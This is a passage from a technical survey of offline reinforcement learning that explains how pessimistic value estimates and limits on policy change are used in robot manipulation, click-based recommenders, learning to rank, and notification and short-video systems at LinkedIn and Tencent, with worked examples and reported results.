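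The developers accept this because they also want to train on videos of people, whose hand movements do not translate into robot actions. A network that estimates the value of a situation can use these videos, whereas a Q-network needs an action for every step.

Over three rounds of data collection and training, a humanoid robot with 50 controlled quantities went from 9 to 16 successes in 20 trials at erasing marks from a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 in 30 trials at putting bread into a toaster. The whole process changed between rounds, so these gains don't measure the effect of optimism alone.

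| System | How it estimates values | What keeps it near the recordings | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Lower of two Q-values | Weighted imitation | 58.7% on laundry |
| Wang and colleagues | High quantile over recorded actions | Probabilities of the old policy | 95% average over eight tasks |
| *ROVE* | Optimistic average of recorded outcomes | Imitation with quality labels | 80% on whiteboard, 87% on toaster |

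The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by success rate. All three systems stay near the recorded data mainly because value estimates are unreliable elsewhere.

### Why practice follows offline training

Recordings made in one place will not cover every shop, object or mistake a robot encounters later, so Wang and colleagues also use deployment as a source of training data. Letting the robot practice also corrects wrong value estimates, as it did for QT-Opt.

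Too much pessimism can make the start of practice harder. Suppose a reliable grasp has a true value of 0.8, but offline training has pushed its estimate down to 0.3. The robot then tries a clumsy grasp that works 40% of the time. The clumsy grasp's estimate rises to about 0.4, so the policy switches to it and stops using the reliable one. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) reduces this problem by limiting how far its penalty can push estimates down.

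Dodeja and colleagues observed both patterns in simulation. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's success rate fell from 70% to 5% during practice, while Cal-QL's rose from 71% to 93%. But calibration did not make up for narrow data. On a kitchen task with only 19 demonstrations, all successful, Cal-QL reached 23% after practice, compared with 69% for plain imitation.

Physical risk returns when the robot practices. Dodeja and colleagues' arm twice pushed so hard against the board that it shut down with a fault while one baseline was learning to insert a peg. Their own method caused no such faults, which they attribute partly to an added imitation term. Here, staying close to demonstrations protected the robot as well as the value estimates.

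### What people add during practice

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show a robot how to recover, but a person can do so by taking over before or after a failure. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the person takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage something. If an attempt fails or runs out of time, the person returns the robot to the position where it failed and completes the task from there.

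The simplest way to use such corrections is to imitate all of them, a method called DAgger. It works only if the corrections are good. Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, tested this on inserting a computer chip into a slot, which requires millimetre precision. People controlling the robot usually needed two or three attempts, so the corrections included hesitation and misses. After one round, imitating every correction lowered success from 46% to 20%, while selecting the parts the critic rated highly raised it to 56%. Two more rounds of selection raised it to 86%.

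The best selection rule depended on the task. A strict rule based on immediate progress worked best for chip insertion. On taking apart and sorting toy blocks, a looser rule reached 84% after one round, compared with 70% for the strict rule and 66% for imitating everything. Long tasks include useful movements that bring no visible progress at first, and the strict rule probably discarded some of them.

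Selecting data this way makes the policy depend on the critic again. Xia and colleagues compared critics that received the current image alone, five past frames or 30 past frames. The five-frame critic responded most clearly to mistakes, and offline training with it produced the best chip-insertion policy, which succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 28% without history and 30% with 30 frames. They conclude that reliable values strongly predict success, but this is still tentative because they compared only three critics, which scored very similarly on some measures.

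Imitating human corrections also failed on the humanoid, producing hesitant policies that did worse than the original model on both tasks. *ROVE* found that operators need time to match their body to the robot's position when they take over, and may pull back a hand or make the situation worse. It therefore marks the end of this adjustment period as a failure, so that these movements do not count as part of the recovery. On the whiteboard task, moving that mark to the start of the takeover lowered success from 13 to 10 out of 20 trials. The difference is small, but it fits the poor results from imitating the corrections.

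*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots that share what they learn, with no additional expert supervision of their actions.

### Failures that need a person

A robot can usually retry a missed grasp. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures that the robot cannot undo, such as spilling water, breaking glass, knocking an object out of reach or damaging the arm in a collision. The reason for caution here is physical risk, since random exploration can cause these failures even if the value estimates are accurate.

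Their system adds two networks to the policy. One predicts the chance of such a failure over the next few steps. If the total risk is above a limit, the other takes over and steers the robot away. With a discount of 0.9 per step, predicted risks of 2%, 5% and 20% add up to

$$0.02+0.9\times0.05+0.9^2\times0.20\approx0.23$$

With a limit of 0.1, the recovery network would act now, although the immediate risk is only 2%. Both networks learn offline and stay fixed during practice.

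Li and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of football. The method reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1% and improved performance by 11.3%. They also prove that avoiding risk speeds up learning, but the proof assumes that safe actions are better for the task on average. This assumption often holds when a failure ends the attempt, but it may not if the fastest route passes close to a wall.

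The risk predictor also needs examples of failures, so the researchers collected demonstrations of actions that led to trouble and of ways to escape it. Pessimism about rare actions needs no examples of harm, but it cannot distinguish dangerous movements from unusual ones. A predictor trained on examples of broken glass, however, may not detect a kind of failure that nobody demonstrated.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most of the effort people spend intervening goes into attempts that are safe but stuck, rather than dangerous ones. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing and takes over when this estimate stops rising. It then guides the robot towards a situation from which an earlier attempt recovered. They train its value estimates with a small CQL penalty to limit overestimation.

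They compared it with ordinary human-guided practice on five real tasks, such as folding a towel and inserting a memory module into a computer.

| Method | Success | Share of practice steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | – |
| Practice with human corrections | 81% | 34.3% |
| The same, with Failure-Aware RL | 77% | 24.6% |
| The same, with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

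Each success rate is based on 100 trials, so the differences between the three practice methods could be due to chance. The reductions in human control are larger. Failure-Aware RL reduced the operators' work even on tasks where most problems were not dangerous, but the robot still needed help when it was safe but making no progress.

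## Recommending one item at a time: lower bounds on predicted clicks

Many recommender systems treat each visit as a single decision. The state, usually called the context, is what the site knows about the visitor, such as earlier purchases, the time of day and the device. The action is the item the site shows, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The log records what the previous recommender showed and whether people clicked. Because there is no next state, no Bellman update carries errors back to earlier decisions. But the recommender still picks the item with the highest predicted click rate, and this alone favors items whose click rates are overestimated.

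### Ten equally good items

Suppose ten items each have a true click rate of 2%, and the old recommender showed each of them to 1,000 visitors. The recorded rates will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 2.7% on average. If a site picks the item with the highest recorded rate, the predicted rate will be about 2.7% but the true rate will still be 2%, an error called the optimiser's curse. The site loses no clicks here because the items are equally good, but it does lose clicks when a worse item looks best because of a few chance clicks, as the high dose did because of two patients.

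### Choosing by a lower bound

In *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems*, Jeunen and Goethals (2023) extend a method they first published in 2021. They estimate how uncertain each predicted click rate is and choose the item with the highest lower bound. Their example has three items and a prior belief that about one visitor in four clicks, weighted as if it came from four extra visitors. For simplicity, the last column below subtracts one standard deviation instead of using their low quantile.

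| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Recorded rate | Estimate with prior | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | **0.36** | 0.22 |
| 3 | 93 | 33 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.30** |

The item with the highest recorded click rate was seen by only two people. With the prior, item 2 has a slightly higher estimate than the others, but only seven visitors saw it. Item 3 has the highest lower bound because its estimate is almost the same as item 2's and is based on far more data.

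Real recommendations depend on the visitor, so Jeunen and Goethals fit a ridge regression, a linear model that pulls its coefficients towards zero. The context $c$ lists the share of the visitor's past views that went to each item. The score of item $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a,c)=c^\top\hat\theta_a-\alpha\sqrt{c^\top\Sigma_a c},\qquad \Sigma_a=(X_a^\top X_a+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ holds the item's coefficients and $X_a$ the contexts in which the old recommender showed it. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior and $\alpha$ the degree of pessimism. If all visitors were alike and $n$ of them had seen the item, the penalty would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, nearly the same as the $c/\sqrt{n}$ rule in the dosing example. With different visitors, the penalty is large when few similar people saw the item, even if many others did. The method doesn't need to know the probabilities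 with which the old recommender chose its items, which importance sampling does.

The tests used RecoGym, a simulator of an online shop, with catalogues of 10 to 250 items. The simulated old recommender showed visitors items they had already viewed, in proportion to the number of views, and replaced a fraction of these with random items. Each training log in the main test had about 800,000 recommendations.

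The curse was strongest with 250 items and no random recommendations. In that setting, the old recommender still varied its choices but only showed visitors items they had already viewed. Choosing by the ordinary estimate gave a click rate of 1.6%, compared with a prediction of about 6.8%. Choosing by the lower bound removed the gap between predicted and actual click rates and raised the actual rate by 28%, to about 2.0%. Across all the settings tested, the average gain in click rate was 16% and the largest was 95%.

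When the log came from entirely random recommendations, the lower bound made predictions more realistic but did not significantly change the click rate. All items had similar amounts of data, so the penalty hardly changed their order. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank (2022)*, which extends lower bounds from single items to ranked lists, also notes that they may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere. Lower bounds help most if the old recommender often showed the good items.

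An ordinary calibration check would have missed the problem, because the models' predictions on the training data were slightly too low on average. The overestimates appeared only among the items that the new policy picked. Subtracting a constant from every prediction could also have closed the gap, but the policy would still have picked the same items.

Jeunen and Goethals used a simulator, so they could judge each value of $\alpha$ by the true click rates, which a company can't see. Their catalogues were also small, while a general shop may have hundreds of thousands of products. They therefore suggest the results apply best to tasks such as choosing among recent news articles.

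Overestimation can cost money in online advertising. An advertiser who values a click at $1 and predicts a click rate of 6.8% would bid 6.8 cents to show an advert. If the true click rate is 1.6%, showing the advert is worth only 1.6 cents. The highest bid wins the auction, and it is likely to come from an advertiser who overestimated.

### Limiting changes to a ranking

Search engines and many shops show a ranked list, which makes clicks harder to interpret because people look at the top more than the bottom. A common correction gives more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to see. If one user in 25 looks at the fifth position, a click there counts 25 times, so one accidental click can push an item to the top.

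Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for changing how much attention each item gets. An item's exposure is the probability that a user looks at it. The new ranking policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\hat U(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot d},\qquad d=\sum_i\frac{\rho_{\text{new}}(i)^2}{\rho_{\text{old}}(i)}$$

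Here $\hat U$ is the estimated number of clicks per query, $N$ the number of logged queries and $Z$ the total exposure in a list. Each $\rho(i)$ is item $i$'s share of that exposure, and $d$ is averaged over queries. For a policy fixed in advance, the true number of clicks is at least this bound with probability $1-\delta$.

In the simulation, each list has five items, and the chance that a user looks at a position is one divided by the square of its rank. Keeping the old ranking gives $d=1$, swapping the bottom two items gives 1.01, and swapping the first and last gives 17.4. Earlier methods treated each complete list as a separate action, so even swapping the bottom two items counted as a completely different action.

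Gupta and colleagues tested their method on three public search datasets with human relevance ratings and simulated clicks. It matched the old ranking's quality after about 125, 350 and 400 logged queries, respectively. Without the penalty, the same method needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. With a billion queries, the two versions did equally well, because the penalty shrinks as the log grows.

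The formal guarantee is very weak in the range where the method helped most. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 400 queries, the penalty is 0.26 clicks per query even for keeping the old ranking. In this simulation, the best and worst possible rankings differ by at most 0.15 clicks per query, so the guarantee could not rule out the worst one. The proof also assumes a fixed policy, but the method searches for the policy with the highest bound on the same clicks, which can again favour a lucky estimate.

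The guarantee also assumes that the model of user attention is correct. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, extended the bound to users who click on top results only because they trust the search engine. They also simulated hostile users who mostly clicked on irrelevant results. The penalized method got much worse as clicks accumulated, because the penalty shrank while the clicks remained misleading. In the main experiment they had set $\delta$ to 0.95, so even when users behaved as the model assumed, the bound was guaranteed to hold only 5% of the time.

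An alternative, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), makes no assumptions about users. It stops rewarding a change once an item's weight in the ranking passes a fixed multiple of its old weight. With a limit of 1.15, moving an item from eighth place to above sixth earns little or no extra reward. With hostile users, ranking quality fell by at most about 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets.

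Limiting how much worse a ranking can get also limits how much better it can get, so Gupta and colleagues loosen the limits as data accumulate. In the experiment where PRPO learned well, an item's weight could rise a hundredfold by 10,000 queries, which restricts only items that the old ranking almost never showed. The hostile-user test used fixed limits instead, so the good learning and the protection were shown under different settings.

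### Small steps from the old policy

Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, written at Netflix and Adobe, penalise changes in the probability of showing each item. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of the new policy and $\mu$ the old policy, then

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is never negative, so the inequality holds for every policy. The right-hand side equals $J(\mu)$ when the new policy is the same as the old policy, $\mu$, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side can't be worse than $\mu$. This guarantee requires knowing the true rewards. Estimates from a finite log can be wrong, and the inequality doesn't give the probability that the new policy is better.

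In its simplest form, the method imitates the logged recommendations but weights each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old recommender showed item A 990 times and got 20 clicks, and showed item B 10 times and got 2 lucky clicks. A policy that picks the item with the highest recorded click rate would always show B. With $\beta=1$, the method raises B's share of recommendations only from 1.0% to 1.3%, and with $\beta=0.2$ it raises it to 7%. However small $\beta$ is, B's share stays below about 9%, because B received 2 of the 22 clicks.

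Liang and Vlassis argue that staying close to the deployed policy suits recommendation because that policy is usually decent and companies retrain often, so small improvements can add up. The argument fails if the deployed policy is poor, since the new one will stay near it.

### What "unsafe" means here

In most of this work, a policy is unsafe if it does worse than the system already in use. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models (2025)* describes the danger as a worse experience for users, which then hurts the business. Gupta and colleagues assume the production ranking is safe because it already serves real users.

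That is a much weaker standard than a clinical rule. A misleading health article that thousands of people clicked has a high estimated click rate and almost no penalty for uncertainty, so ranking by a lower bound would favour it. If the old ranking already put the article first, the limits on changing the ranking would help keep it there.

### Items that never reach the shortlist

With a very large catalogue, a site doesn't have time to score every item carefully. A fast program, called a candidate generator, first picks a shortlist, and a slower one ranks it. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) studies how to choose between such two-stage systems using old logs. Changing the generator changes which items the ranker can choose, so a good ranker can't make up for a shortlist that leaves out the best item. Chapagain proves that judging generators by a separate retrieval score, without considering what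 the ranker will do, can lose all of the possible reward.

CASP estimates each system's value and subtracts a penalty for relying on rare combinations of generator and item:

$$\hat V(\pi)-\lambda B(\pi),\qquad B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{g,i}\frac{\pi(g,i)^2}{\mu(g,i)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(g,i)$ and $\mu(g,i)$ are the probabilities that the new and old systems use generator $g$ and then show item $i$. Suppose the old system used a generator for 5% of visits and its ranker then showed a certain item on 2% of those visits, so the combination occurred in one visit in 1,000. A new system that always used this combination would have $B=1{,}000$, and only about 1,000 of a million logged visits would be relevant to it.

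If the old system never shortlisted the item, $\mu$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The item's estimated value then comes entirely from a model's prediction, with no clicks to correct it. Chapagain's guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the old system sometimes made every choice the new one might make. CASP can measure how often a new system would make choices outside the logged data, but the item has to be shown to find out whether people click on it.

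Even for items with some data, the guarantee can be uninformative. It limits the loss from pessimism to $\lambda B$ for the best system, before sampling error. If that system has $B=1{,}000$ and $\lambda$ is 0.001, the limit is 1, the full range of a click reward. In simulations and on a reconstructed dataset of film ratings, CASP chose systems with better support, but not always those with the highest value. Chapagain presents CASP as a way to decide which systems are credible enough for a live test.

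### Checking against live tests

Companies can test a new recommender with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or the new system and compare the results. Hospitals can rarely test a treatment policy this way. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo to check estimates from old logs.

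Importance sampling worked poorly because there are so many possible rankings. Some were far more likely under the new system than under the old one, which gave them very large weights. In one test, the estimate was stable enough only if the researchers capped weights below about 100, but limiting the worst-case bias required a cap above $10^{23}$. With a cap of 100, the estimate left out much of the reward from rankings that the new system chose far more often than the old one.

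The other estimators rescale the total to make up for the weight the cap removes. Using a single rescaling for all users can give a wrong estimate when groups of users differ. In the paper's example, registered customers are 10% of users, and a new system raises their average reward from 10 to 12. The average for everyone else stays at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers only, rescaling the total gives 1.8, so the improvement looks like a loss. Rescaling each group separately gives the correct 2.1.

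| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Precision of offline decisions | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Rescaled overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Rescaled within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Rescaled for each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The capped estimate was pessimistic about new behaviour, and it missed nearly two thirds of real improvements. Gilotte and colleagues consider such misses worse than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one unsuccessful test, whereas an improvement that fails the offline check may never get tested. For a sepsis policy, a false alarm could lead to patients' deaths, so recommender systems and sepsis treatment need different degrees of pessimism. Even the best estimator correlated only moderately with the live results, and with 39 tests the margins of error are wide.

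Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) report in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that companies typically screen candidate algorithms with offline estimates and make the final decision with a live test. But they found that the usual analysis of a live test, which compares average rewards, can be worse than offline estimates at picking the better algorithm. In one simulated comparison of two similar algorithms, it picked the wrong one in 27.5% of trials, while importance sampling on old data did so in 9.1%.

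Each offline estimate was noisier on its own, but both used the same log, so an unusually good set of visitors raised both, and much of the error cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. The two groups in a live test contain different people, so their errors don't cancel. Konishi and colleagues use this idea to analyse live tests and reach the usual error rate with half the data. The advantage depends on the algorithms being similar and on the log covering the choices both make.

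*Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) applies the same cancellation to training at the social media company ShareChat. The method uses data from a separate policy with extra randomness to estimate how much a new policy improves on the production policy, and maximises a lower bound on that difference. In a 14-day live test on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform, the optimised reward rose by between 0.14% and 0.32% (95% interval). In a separate test on 6.4 million users, a policy trained to maximise a lower bound on its own value, rather than on its improvement over production, gained between 0.04% and 0.27%. The intervals overlap, so the tests don't establish which objective is better.

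Both pessimistic policies improved their target metric with real users, but by far less than the 28% gain in the shop simulator. Neither had a detectable effect on retention (whether users keep coming back).

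## Recommending over many visits: short videos, notifications and loss of variety

A click predictor treats each recommendation as a separate decision, but what a platform shows now can affect what the user does later. A misleading cover picture may get a click from a viewer who leaves a few seconds later. A notification may bring someone back today but, if it is one of twenty that week, lead them to turn notifications off. Companies that want to account for these later effects treat a session or a week of notifications as a sequence of decisions, each followed by a reward. They then need Q-values, and the Bellman update can again pass overestimates back to earlier decisions.

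They also have to decide what to reward. Watch time, likes and return visits are easy to record, but each can rise without the person being better off. For example, a policy rewarded for watch time can increase its reward by picking longer videos.

### How much a like should count

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, describe a policy for a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users. They all worked at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, but do not name the platform. It already had a model that predicted how a user would respond to each candidate video, for example by finishing, liking or sharing it. The policy decides how much each prediction counts towards the video's final score:

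$$f(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i\log(o_i+\beta_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is a prediction, $\beta_i$ is a small constant and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The policy's action is a set of 12 such weights, which it chooses each time the user requests videos.

Suppose a user will finish video A with probability 0.80 and like it with probability 0.02. The probabilities for video B are 0.50 and 0.05. If finishing has a weight of 1 and the constants are zero, A ranks above B until the weight on likes exceeds 0.51. A small change in one weight can therefore reorder thousands of candidates.

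The reward is a weighted sum of what the user did, including time watched, the share of the video played, and interactions such as likes and comments. Zhang and colleagues set the weights based on how each behaviour related to the time users later spent in the app. Time in the app is therefore the underlying goal. The relation may not be causal, since people who like many videos may be heavy users anyway.

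The policy maximises "long-term" reward only within one session. Sessions in the data average fewer than four interactions (11.2 million interactions in 3.1 million sessions). The reward does not directly count whether the user comes back the next day.

The policy uses the original version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which here can shift each proposed weight by at most 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Half of the training data came from showing real users rankings based on random weights, and the other half from adding noise to the weights of the current policy.

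### Screening before a month of live use

A bad policy could drive users away, so the team screened candidates with a conservative version of fitted Q evaluation (FQE). It finds the Q-function that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under test and this $\alpha$, set to 0.0005, is the strength of the penalty. The first term is the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), applied to the test instead of the training. It lowers a policy's score for choosing weights that are rare in the logs. This addresses a weakness of ordinary FQE, which gave impossible values for some ventilator policies, but it also favours policies that stay close to the old ones.

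The remaining candidates then ran in an A/B test on the platform for about a month. The baseline used Bayesian optimisation to find a single set of weights for all users. In the table, TD3 is TD3+BC without the term that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

| Policy | Conservative FQE value | Time in app | Share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −648 | not tested live | not tested live |
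| TD3, less weight on unfamiliar actions | −297 | −0.51% | +16.06% |
| BCQ, trained on random weights only | 3.0 | +0.86% | −1.28% |
| BCQ, main version | 4.1 | +2.22% | +9.12% |
| CQL | 5.2 | +2.32% | +10.26% |
| BCQ, more reward for interactions | – | +2.55% | +9.65% |

TD3's Q-values grew exponentially early in training, and it chose extreme weights that were absent from the logs. The team did not deploy it to users. Its score of −648 is best read as a sign that the policy was choosing actions outside the logged data, not as a forecast of its performance.

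Zhang and colleagues report that the offline scores agreed completely with the live results, but this is true only for time spent in the app. The scores ranked the four policies tested live in the right order on that measure, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The lowest-scoring of the four had by far the largest increase in positive interactions, although people spent less time in the app, so whether it was the best or the worst depends on the measure.

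CQL did slightly better than the main BCQ version on both measures. The team preferred BCQ because its outputs varied less, which they consider essential on a large platform. The gains of 2.550% and 9.651% in the paper's summary come from the version that gave more reward for interactions. Extra reward for watch time raised time in the app by only 0.04 percentage points over the main version, whereas extra reward for interactions raised it by 0.33. Interactions are rare, but they are probably a better sign of what a user enjoys.

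### Loosening the limits at Tencent

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion* that the 2022 system ran in several Tencent recommenders for years. They argue that its limits were too strict because offline methods assume no knowledge of how the exploration data was generated. A company that collects its own data has this information. In the new system, exploration adds a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15 to each weight of the current policy, and training does not constrain the policy within that range.

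If the current weight on likes is 0.40, for instance, the data cover weights from 0.25 to 0.55. A learned weight of 0.50 receives no penalty. The penalty jumps to 1 just above 0.55 and reaches 2.7 at 0.64, before multiplication by a constant. A second penalty applies when 24 separately trained Q-networks disagree. The team repeats exploration and training five times, so the range covered by the data can move a little each day.

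They tested the system for a week in the short-video channel of Tencent News. The baseline was an evolution strategy that considers only immediate reward. It searches for a small network that gives each user personal weights.

| Policy | Videos watched for over 10 seconds | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no pessimism | +1.39% | +0.81% |
| CQL | +1.62% | +0.95% |
| BCQ, the 2022 method | +1.79% | +0.98% |
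| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | +2.09% | +1.15% |
| New system | +4.64% | +1.74% |

Pessimism made little difference here. DDPG, which failed on offline robot data, beat the baseline and came within 0.34 percentage points of IQL in watch time. Perhaps the noisy exploration data covered enough of the useful weights. The new system's larger lead does not show how much the looser limits helped, because the system learned from its own five rounds of exploration while the other methods learned from a different dataset. Liu and colleagues also tested a version trained on a single round of the narrower exploration. It scored 0.7941 on their offline ranking measure, close to the full system's 0.7953 and above IQL's 0.7906, but its training data also differed from IQL's.

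*An Enhanced-State Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Multi-Task Fusion* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that chooses separate weights for every pair of user and video. The paper reports that it raised the number of videos watched for over 10 seconds by another 3.84% but watch time by only 0.58%, so watch time per such video fell by about 3%. Users may have found more videos worth starting, or the policy may have learned to get people past the ten-second mark. *xMTF* (2025) continues this line of research without a fixed formula for combining the scores.

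### Deciding when to send a notification

LinkedIn used offline learning to decide whether to send a notification. Its earlier system predicted how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit, and sent it if the relative increase exceeded a threshold. A rise from 20% to 22%, for example, is a relative increase of 10%. With a threshold of zero, the system would send every notification that made a visit even slightly more likely, which would soon annoy people. Engineers therefore had to tune the threshold in live tests, which took one to three weeks each time.

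In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) replaced this rule for messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, their policy either sends the best message in a user's queue or holds it back. It earns a reward if the user visits before the next decision. They used a double deep Q-network (DDQN) without CQL and trained it on a week of data that included some random decisions.

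In a simulator, only 38 of 128 policies trained with different settings did better than the policy that collected the data, so choosing the right one offline was essential. In a week-long live test at LinkedIn, the chosen policy raised visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications, and the click rate rose by 4.53%. Users also unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often, mostly because they received fewer, since unfollows per notification fell by only about 1%.

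For a second system, which also handled urgent messages, Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added the CQL penalty to a DDQN. The reward combined three goals:

$$r=\omega_s\,[\text{visits}]+\omega_c\,[\text{predicted click}]-\omega_v\,[\text{notification sent}]$$

Suppose the weights are 1 for visits, 0.5 for clicks and 0.1 for the penalty on sending. A notification that adds 0.06 expected visits and has a 6% chance of a click then has an immediate reward of 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.10 = −0.01, so it isn't worth sending unless it brings later benefits. If the penalty were 0.08, it would be worth sending. LinkedIn based its weights partly on earlier experiments and on estimates of how each measure related to its long-term goals.

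The live test compared the network with and without CQL against the best existing system, which used supervised predictions.

| Policy | Visits | Weekly active users | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | no significant change | −0.69% | +7.72% | −7.79% |
| DDQN with CQL | +0.24% | +0.18% | −1.73% | +2.26% |

Without the penalty, LinkedIn would have sent more notifications for roughly the same number of clicks and lost weekly users. This is unusually direct evidence for pessimism, because the test compared the same algorithm with and without the penalty on real users. The size of the benefit is less certain, since results without CQL varied more between training runs in offline tests, and another run might have done better or worse. LinkedIn gave the CQL policy to all users.

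In another live test, the reward used a model's predicted visits instead of recorded visits, because people visit for many reasons unrelated to notifications. This raised visits by a further 0.35% while cutting notifications by 1.44%. Prabhakar and colleagues chose which policies to test using a simple form of importance sampling that corrects only the current decision. Across six policies, its estimates were too high but tracked the live results closely for notification volume and less closely for weekly active users, the longest-term measure.

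### What replaced CQL

By 2025, LinkedIn had found a policy that did better than the CQL policy it was using, as Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*. The new policy was a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded decisions, given a target for future reward. LinkedIn set the target fairly high, at around the 70th percentile of the future rewards estimated from the records for that situation.

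In a one-week test on 2% of users, the transformer increased visits by 0.72% and reduced notifications by 1.68%, with no significant change in click rate. It had more information about each user than the CQL network did. When the team gave a larger CQL network the same information, training became unstable. The test therefore compared two whole systems, and one advantage of the transformer was that it could use the extra data.

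Ocejo and colleagues also found that CQL policies trained on the same data could behave very differently from one another. In 2022, Prabhakar and colleagues had found CQL more consistent than a plain DDQN. Both findings can be true, because CQL can be more consistent than DDQN and still vary more than supervised imitation usually does.

The transformer still tended to avoid unfamiliar actions, because it learned by imitation. Its training records came from the CQL policy with some random decisions mixed in, and it predicted 96.7% of the recorded decisions correctly. This kept it close to the CQL policy without needing Q-values for decisions that the records lacked.

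Advertising has a similar problem, since more adverts earn money now but may shorten the visit. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies offline learning to this problem and reports a live test against random assignment, which is easier to beat than the tuned systems used as baselines at LinkedIn and Tencent.

### When caution favours what is already popular

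A recommender has more data on popular items, so a penalty for uncertainty tends to favour them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer. Some of these researchers worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

Suppose a platform has two kinds of video. For one user, it predicts a reward of 0.80 for comedy, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.82 for woodworking, with an uncertainty of 0.20 because few people have watched woodworking videos. If the policy subtracts half the uncertainty from each prediction, comedy scores 0.79 and woodworking scores 0.72, so the platform shows only comedy.

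If the user leaves after three comedies in a row, the session earns 2.4. Alternating between comedy and woodworking might keep the user for ten videos and earn 8.1. Even if the platform had overestimated woodworking and its true value were only 0.50, alternating would earn 6.5. The cautious choice accounts correctly for each video's uncertainty but still produces a worse session. The next training log will also contain even less woodworking, which can worsen the imbalance.

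Gao and colleagues build on MOPO, the model-based method that subtracts a penalty where its model may be wrong. Their version, DORL, adds a term for variety:

$$\tilde r=\hat r-\lambda_1P_U+\lambda_2P_E,\qquad P_E=H(\beta)-\log|A|$$

$P_U$ is the uncertainty and $|A|$ is the number of items. $H(\beta)$ is the entropy of the next item that earlier recommenders showed to users with the same recent history. It is high when those recommenders varied what they showed. $P_E$ is zero when every item was equally likely to be shown and negative otherwise.

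In the example, suppose that comedy followed comedy 95% of the time, and that both kinds were equally likely after woodworking. $P_E$ is then −0.49 after comedy and 0 after woodworking. With $\lambda_2=0.2$, comedy's value falls to 0.69 while woodworking's stays at 0.72, so the policy shows woodworking.

This rewards choices that lead to situations where past recommendations varied. It doesn't measure whether the user is bored, and it may not help the rarest items. If only one person saw a video, the log has at most one example of what came next, so the estimated entropy is zero and the penalty is as large as possible.

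### Longer sessions under a written quit rule

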